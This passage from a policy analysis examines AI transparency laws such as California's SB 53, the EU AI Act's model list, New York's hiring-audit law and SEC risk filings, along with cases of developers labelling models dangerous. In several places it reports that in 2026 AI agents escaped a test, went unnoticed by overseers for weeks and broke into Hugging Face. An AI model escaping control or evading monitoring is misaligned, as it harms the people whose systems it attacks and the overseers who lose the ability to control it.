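California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new model they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Anthropic posted a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 and kept its older, voluntary safety policy alongside it.

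Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California gets the summaries but not the test data behind them, and cannot independently verify what it gets. SB 53 also has no register of the developers it covers, so there is no official record of who should have published a framework. A list like the EU's would fill that gap.

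The first public dispute over the law began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, according to Fortune (2026). The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These would guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording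 was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model with high cybersecurity risk also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. It had explained this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI may have been honestly uncertain about the rule, but it wrote the rule itself. It also clarified the wording in the launch document for the model whose safeguards were in question, which was a bad time to resolve an ambiguity in its own favour. SB 53 legally binds companies to their own text, so they benefit from ambiguous wording unless the state or a court decides what it means. California does not seem to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

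In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said the company had not done so for its latest models. This complaint should be easier to settle than the first, because whether a document is online is a question of fact and depends much less on how one reads the framework.

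OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. In August 2026, after its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident, rather than the duty to publish, changed its public position.

California sued OpenAI over the same incident in November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of both endangering and misleading the public. The state argues that OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight,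 but for weeks missed signs that its agents were getting out. If that argument succeeds, any reassurance a developer publishes could expose it to liability, so some developers will take more care to do what they say and others will say less.

### Employers who posted nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers, not AI developers, but researchers have studied compliance with it more closely than with any other law of this kind. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex each year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

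The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20/25, or 0.8. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice about the tool. An employer that posted nothing may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule the other factors. Each employer decides whether its own use fits that description, and outsiders cannot see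 how it decided.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no tool, use one lightly, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer is complying.

Nearly all the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because most tools are fair, or because employers with embarrassing results posted nothing. An employer can give the tool's score slightly less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. Outsiders then can't distinguish it from the many employers that have no tool, just as they can't tell which of the silent managers in Dye's model have bad news and which have no news.

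Regulators with more time and authority also disagreed about how many companies complied. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, audited the city agency in charge. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about the law never reached the right office. An agency that depends on complaints but never receives most of them will detect few refusals to publish, however many there are.

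The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves less room for honest doubt than New York's "substantially assist", though developers can still argue about what to count. The Commission can also designate smaller models using the criteria in the annex, which require judgements much more like New York's. The Commission makes those judgements itself, and New York's main mistake was not giving them to a regulator.

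### Warnings to investors

Companies with shares on American stock exchanges must describe their material risks in filings to the SEC. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that misleads investors can be held liable. These filings are one of the few places where large companies have to write about what could go wrong with their AI.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the warnings with what later went wrong. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports before and after the incident.

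In half of these cases (950), the company did not mention that type of risk in either the filing in force at the time or the next one. In another 845, the company had warned of the risk beforehand and kept the warning. Companies added a warning after the incident in 99 cases and dropped it in seven. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a driver-assistance error, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company that mentions many risks will match some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms would have followed a warning. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so companies left out social harms far more consistently than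 chance could explain.

Companies that omitted warnings were not necessarily refusing to disclose. A harm that costs the company nothing may not be material, in which case the law does not require a warning. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat the missing warnings as silence, not violations. The AI Act's systemic risks could largely fall into this category, since most of the victims would not be customers. The filings also leave out companies that were private during the period, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

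In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index named AI as a material risk, and by 2025 the figure was 72%. The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its text to mention the incident. Earlier research on cybersecurity also gives a reason to doubt that the increase in warnings is progress. Companies that warned of cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer one later, but this link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include the warning regardless of their actual exposure.

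A warning can lose its meaning if every company gives it. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have weak security and a 30% chance of a breach, and the other 80 have a 5% chance. If 16 of the weak companies and eight of the others give a warning, the average chance of a breach is 22% among companies that warn and 6% among those that don't. If all 100 warn, readers can't use the warning to tell which companies are riskier and can only estimate a 10% chance for each, even though more companies are disclosing.

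An entry on the EU's list would be more informative at first, because companies can't add their own models out of caution and most models will not be on it. That advantage would shrink as the list grew.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI developer can also avoid publicity by not releasing the model. Developers use their strongest models internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, which is called internal deployment. These models often lack the safeguards in the versions customers use. Kwon and Casper note that companies commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and give them access to company code and let them launch training runs.

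Most of the EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act's definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before then. On the simplest reading, a developer could train the world's most powerful model and use it internally every day for years without ever appearing on the Article 52(6) list.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out a case against that reading:

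1. A model can do useful work inside a company only as part of a larger AI system with tools and permissions.
2. The Act covers developers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes a company's own use.
3. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, provides that a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

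Pistillo adds that it would be odd if the Act covered an ordinary model inside a company's system but not a far more powerful one. But the recital can only help to interpret the Act's articles, and it also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research, a term it doesn't define. And a model that runs only on servers in California may not be in service in the EU unless staff in the EU use its output. Pistillo calls the question open, and a developer that doesn't notify the Commission of an internal model could be acting in good faith.

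The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, quoted by Andrš, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. That argument is stronger for a model in a test environment than for one that writes a company's production code every day.

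No public evidence shows that any developer has kept a model internal to avoid the EU's duties or its list. Developers were already holding models back before the rule existed. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Developers also have other reasons to wait, such as safety testing, a shortage of computing power, and the advantage of using a better model than their rivals can buy. Keeping a model internal permanently would mean giving up all the revenue from selling it, a very high price for a leading developer to pay to stay off a list.

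Delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice. A developer could use a model internally for a few extra months and put off the duties, and perhaps the model's entry on the list, until release. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. A jump in that lead just after the Commission publishes its list would be a first sign of such delays, though longer testing or scarce chips could also cause a jump.

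California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, so it gives developers less reason to keep a model internal to avoid state oversight. But SB 53 also requires a public report only when a developer releases the model, and until then the state receives the developer's summaries in confidence. The EU could close more of the gap by requiring developers to notify it of internal models above the threshold and publishing the number of such models without naming them.

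## Cases in which an AI model or company was publicly called dangerous

A few developers have announced that their own models might be dangerous, and in two cases they withheld the model from the public. The US government has also attached damaging labels to AI companies. These cases are the closest evidence of what happens when a public warning names a model or company.

Any one of these cases proves little, because there is no comparison company to show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without the warning, and the warnings often came close to a product launch, a funding round or a legal order. Journalists also prefer the alarming part of a story. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon...*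 (Nolan, 2025) includes that caveat in its text but not in its headline.

### GPT-2, withheld and then released

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was good at writing fake news, and declined to release it in full. It first published a version with 8% of the parameters, then one with about a quarter in May, one with half in August, and the full model in November. The episode made OpenAI, then a small laboratory, famous, and some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

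OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study the risks of release. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2, and the average rose only from 6.72 out of 10 for the half-size model to 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI gave that small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that by November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

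It is unclear whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was justified. Delaying the release may have prevented some misuse, but *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It also records how other developers reacted. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back large models too, while Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded OpenAI's intentions but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

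### Warnings that came with safeguards

The next prominent warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger protection once a model reaches a set danger level, or when the company cannot show that the model is well below it.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the protections the company added for Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Separate AI systems called classifiers check prompts and answers and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, because a thief would have to copy a very large file.

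This was a real investment in safety, but public attention to the label probably did not cause it. Anthropic had foreseen the need when it launched its previous model, and it prepared the safeguards before it announced the label. Its 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had safeguards for them probably mattered more, because late safeguards would have delayed the product. "We really don't want to impact customers," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. With the EU's list, the label would come first and any pressure on the developer would follow.

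Anthropic also judged its own compliance, and Perrigo notes that it faced no outside penalty for breaking the policy except possible damage to its reputation. On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises just as they began to matter. The later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raised the same problem at OpenAI.

Four weeks after the Opus 4 launch, OpenAI told Axios that it expected its coming models to reach a high level of biological risk under its own framework (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In July it gave its first "High" rating for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* calls the rating a precaution. In August, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 used nearly the same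 words about the model's reasoning version.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's rating matching Anthropic's is that both companies' models were approaching the same level at about the same time. On one hard biology benchmark, ChatGPT Agent answered four questions out of ten, against 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had no such rating, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. One piece of evidence suggests that OpenAI instead issued the rating so as not to look less advanced than Anthropic. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that ChatGPT Agent scored about the same as o3 on tests of dangerous capabilities.

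The rating also led OpenAI to make the product refuse suspicious requests, send some to experts for review and increase its monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access, found seven "universal" attacks, each able to defeat the safeguards generally, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release. The institute might have found them without any rating. But, as the LessWrong post points out, the rating changed the purpose of the safeguards. OpenAI now relied on them to argue that the product was safe, whereas it had previously relied on its models being too weak to do much harm.

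A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information. Outside testers soon got it to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and an xAI adviser replied that the company had run tests but not published them. The same issue of Transformer mentions reports that xAI was seeking money at a valuation of $200 billion, so the lack of published safety information did not obviously deter investors.

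### The model Anthropic would not sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

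A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so no rule required it, unlike the safeguards for Opus 4. The report also concludes that the catastrophic risks covered by that policy, such as help with biological weapons, remained low. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing wide use by staff, which began on 24 February.

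On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the less restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. About 15 weeks passed between the first wide use by staff and public sale.

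### Caution or marketing

Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, described the restriction as either "extreme caution or ingenious marketing". It could be both, because a true warning about what a model can do also advertises the model, and the company may want both effects. Outsiders can, however, check whether the warning was true.

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*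 does not claim that the model could break into a well-protected system.

Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Sceptics asked why Anthropic had held back a model that a competitor could match within weeks. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better at the attack, since a model with a 30% success rate would succeed two or fewer times in ten about 38% of the time.

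In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provided better data. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Part of the confusion arose because some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while the partners received a stronger one. The stronger version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed that attack.

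The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed than those results on writing attacks. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

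Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and later events support that conclusion. The break-ins at outside organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in July show that models of this generation could attack real systems. They happened during the companies' own tests, so they provide little evidence of what criminals with a subscription could do. The charge of exaggeration is weak for the models' ability to exploit flaws and stronger for their ability to find them. The charge that Anthropic enjoyed the publicity is harder to test, because the attention was valuable but giving up nine weeks of general sales was costly.

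### What investors and rivals did

Two days after the announcement, shares in US software companies fell sharply. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) links the fall to the restricted release. Investors seem to have taken the warning as a sign of how powerful the model was and sold shares in companies whose products it might expose or replace.

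Within eight days of the announcement, investors had offered to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). In February the company had been valued at $350 billion before new investment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that the company raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, while promising a wide release of a Mythos model within weeks.

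The danger label did not stop Anthropic from raising money, but the company's sales explain the valuation it was offered better than the label does. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $30 billion in early April 2026. Almost none of that revenue can have come from a model that Anthropic had just declined to sell. Under the prestige and stigma model, the label may have been worth something to Anthropic, but nobody can separate its value from that of the business.

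If companies race for danger ratings, rivals should announce their own soon after the first. They did so at least twice.

| Warning | What another developer did | Gap | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | Hugging Face and the Allen Institute's team hold back large models | About three months | They shared the concern |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, May 2025 | OpenAI predicts its first "High" rating | Four weeks | Both companies' models were reaching the same level |
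| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | One week | OpenAI had begun its programme in February |

In the last case, which looks most like a race and which the press treated as one, Anthropic's announcement affected at most when and how OpenAI presented its own model. OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme two months before Mythos, after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026). OpenAI is also unlikely to have built and checked a specialised model in a week.

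OpenAI promised thousands of verified defenders access to its cybersecurity model rather than trying to sound more frightening than Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasts this with Anthropic's 11 organisations, though Reuters counted around 40 companies. A week later, OpenAI was demonstrating the model to US officials and had started briefing the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The two companies were competing for government and corporate customers, and a reputation for dangerous capability helped both get meetings.

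These cases are evidence that companies use danger as a selling point, but not that any company cut its testing short to earn a rating, which would be the harmful kind of racing. The ratings in 2025 and 2026 came with extra safeguards or restricted access. An entry on the EU's list would bring the same prestige without the details about precautions that these companies published when they chose the label themselves.

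### The order of 12 June

Three days after the public release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later authorised release to specific partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

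This label took a named model off the market faster than any other government label has, mainly through legal force rather than publicity. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security) reports that the government did not publish the letter, so the public learned of it from Anthropic, which said the concern was reports of users bypassing the safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one. Outsiders could not tell from this how dangerous the models were, or whether Anthropic had fixed anything in the 19 days.

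A rival felt the effects as well. The government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

The order may also have made developers less frank. Anthropic had described its models in more alarming terms than its competitors used, and it received a binding order while OpenAI received a request. A developer could reasonably conclude that alarming warnings invite intervention, and tone down its next one. But Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration that year, which could explain the harsher treatment just as well.

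### A quarrel over contracts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude, not because of how dangerous the company's models were. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label soon afterwards. The US normally reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, as Anthropic's side argued in a hearing covered by Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

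The Pentagon had made its two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled against it in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In early September the government told that court that the San Francisco ruling did not help Anthropic there, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

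The case is a useful test of official stigma because the label was about as hostile as a government can make it. Anthropic kept its two conditions and went to court. Private investors more than doubled their valuation of the company while the label was in force. The government itself was inconsistent, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was testing Mythos in April. Anthropic lost government work, and nobody can say how much faster it would have grown without the label. But customers and investors who thought they understood the dispute apparently judged the company for themselves.

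An official label can therefore lose its meaning when readers suspect a political motive. The EU's list is less open to that suspicion because most entries depend on a published numerical threshold. Designations below the threshold depend on the Commission's judgement, so they would be easier to dismiss, particularly if most of the companies named were American.

### Six Chinese companies named for copying

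On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The method, called distillation, is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. This accusation too concerns conduct, and whether a company copied a model does not establish how dangerous its own model is.

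The agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The companies would have little reason to boast about this description, since it implies that they could not have built their models alone. It stigmatizes them without giving them the prestige that a place on a list of the most powerful models might bring.

There is no public evidence that any of the six changed its behaviour because of the advisory, and an earlier accusation gives little reason to expect such a change. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing in a message to American diplomats, and that China's embassy in Washington had denied it. Companies protected by a rival government have less to fear from American disapproval,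 and the same may be true of Chinese developers on a European list.

The advisory could still help American developers, even if being named does not change how the six companies behave. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it specifies which American models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, and the agencies urged American developers to protect their work. Developers can use those details to look for suspicious accounts and close them.

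## What secrecy protects and what it costs

The Chinese companies accused of distillation did not need an official list to find the American models they wanted to copy. Developers still have reasons to want their models kept off such a list, and the trade-secret proviso in Article 52(6) gives them a legal basis for asking. They can argue that an entry would reveal a commercial secret, spoil a product launch, point thieves to a valuable target or spur rivals on. These arguments are much stronger for a model that nobody outside the company knows about than for one already on sale.

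### What a name gives away

EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). The name of a model on sale is not secret, so it does not qualify. But the developer may have kept secret that the model's training passed 10^25 FLOP, and listing the model would usually confirm that.

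A public entry would reveal little about the training compute of the largest models, since Epoch AI already estimates them to be far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would reveal more about a borderline model. Suppose Epoch estimates a model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from its benchmark scores. That method's average error is a factor of 2.2, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 × 10^25. An entry would suggest that the figure is at least 1.0 × 10^25, but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Rivals still wouldn't know whether the developer had used 10^25 FLOP or three times as much, and they would learn nothing about the training data or methods.

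Even the existence of an unreleased model may be a secret. Suppose a developer realises on 1 February that a training run will pass the threshold, and it plans to launch the model in September. It must notify the Commission by 15 February. If the Commission updated the list at once, competitors would hear of the model about seven months before its launch. The developer could lose the surprise of the launch, and customers might put off buying its current model.

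But the Commission doesn't have to publish that quickly. Article 52(6) requires it to keep the list up to date but sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry must contain. The Commission could wait until the model launches, or list it under a code name until then. Protecting a launch is therefore a reason to delay an entry but not to omit it permanently.

### What rivals learned from fracking forms

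The best evidence on what competitors gain from compulsory disclosure comes from fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release gas or oil. When American states began to require companies to publish the chemicals they used, the companies objected that this would give away trade secrets.

*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) tested that objection in Pennsylvania. For more than a year, companies there had to report their chemicals to the state, but competitors and the public had little access to the data. Fetter and colleagues obtained those early reports through public-records requests and other means, which let them compare what companies did before and after rivals could see the data.

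The companies' objection had some merit. Once the recipes were public, companies' mixtures became more alike. Wells were more productive when their mixtures resembled those the best companies had published. Companies also experimented less, meaning that wells with mixtures far from those used before became rarer. The decline was sharpest among the most productive companies, whose experiments others copied most.

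Companies in Pennsylvania could see the ingredients, location and output of each rival's wells. They benefited from copying a well only when they knew it was in the same part of the state as their own, where the rock is similar. A list of AI models would reveal far less. The Pennsylvania results are a better argument against also publishing detailed training methods, some of which developers also use to make models safer.

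Disclosure can also be worthwhile even if it discourages some experiments. Covert and Sweeney (2022), in *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, modelled drilling in Pennsylvania, which at the time kept drilling information secret, and West Virginia, which disclosed it. Disclosure tempts a company to wait for its neighbour to drill first, but it also lets every company learn from each well. They estimate that full disclosure would have created 49% more value than complete secrecy in one state and 160% more in the other. The gain comes from companies learning faster from one another, which people worried about an AI race would like to avoid.

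The race models show that news of a rival's lead can be dangerous even if it doesn't reveal how the rival got ahead. This danger, too, comes mainly from listing models before they are released.

### Lists of targets

A list could also help thieves decide which company to attack. The United States faced a more serious version of this problem with chemical plants. Since 1999, plants that hold large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals have had to file risk management plans with the EPA. Each plan describes the plant's accident history and safety measures, and estimates how many people live within reach of a worst-case release.

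The FBI warned that posting worst-case scenarios online would help terrorists choose targets. Congress restricted access to them in 1999, and the government made them available in federal reading rooms, where visitors could take notes but not copies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, EPA took the rest of the plans off its website. Campaigners obtained much of the material through information requests and put it back online. EPA offered a public search tool again in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025.

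It is hard to say whether the removal prevented an attack or made plants less careful. EPA removed every plant's plan at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the information never fully disappeared because the campaigners had copies.

A worst-case plan gives an attacker an address, a chemical and an estimate of the number of possible victims, none of which a model's name reveals. Thieves already know that OpenAI's models are valuable. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a model a company uses only internally, and for a small company whose security lags behind its capabilities. The reading rooms are a useful precedent for those cases, since the Commission could show sensitive entries to approved researchers without posting them online.

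### Who decides what is secret

*Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn and to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It refers to exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" with authorities as the reason for confidentiality and lists the Act's effective implementation among the interests to protect.

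Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators may disclose information only when "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access simply by asserting that something is secret. The first point overstates the rule, because "strictly necessary" limits the data authorities may request from companies, not what they may publish. The second is more serious, because neither Article 78 nor Article 52(6) lays down a procedure for testing a company's claim.

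The European Commission has since written such a procedure for a different purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs its evaluations of models and the proceedings that can lead to fines. In those proceedings, the Commission can make a company mark each passage it considers secret, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it has removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. It may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least another week away.

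These rules cover documents in the Commission's case files, not entries on the Article 52(6) list. The Commission could apply the same approach to the list, and Margoni and King offer a legal argument for this, although they write about the public summaries of training data. They rely on CK v Dun & Bradstreet, a case about an automated credit check, in which the Court of Justice held that a blanket claim of trade secrecy cannot defeat a person's right to information. An authority has to weigh the interests in each case. Margoni and King would place the burden of proof on the company, let the authority decide, and require it to record its reasons so that a court can review them.

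The case concerned an individual's rights over personal data, and nobody has a comparable right to see a model's name. But the principle that a company can't judge its own secrecy claim applies well to model listings.

An authority can review confidentiality claims effectively only if it has enough time. According to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, EPA reported in 2005 that 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals under US chemicals law contained such claims. The Society of Environmental Journalists describes a backlog of these claims that keeps information out of public view. The Commission would have far fewer claims to consider, since even GovAI's high forecast for 2028 is about 300 models.

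### When secrecy is free to claim

Most American oil and gas states let companies decide which fracking chemicals to keep secret, with little or no oversight. Companies file a form for each well with FracFocus, an online registry that opened in 2011.

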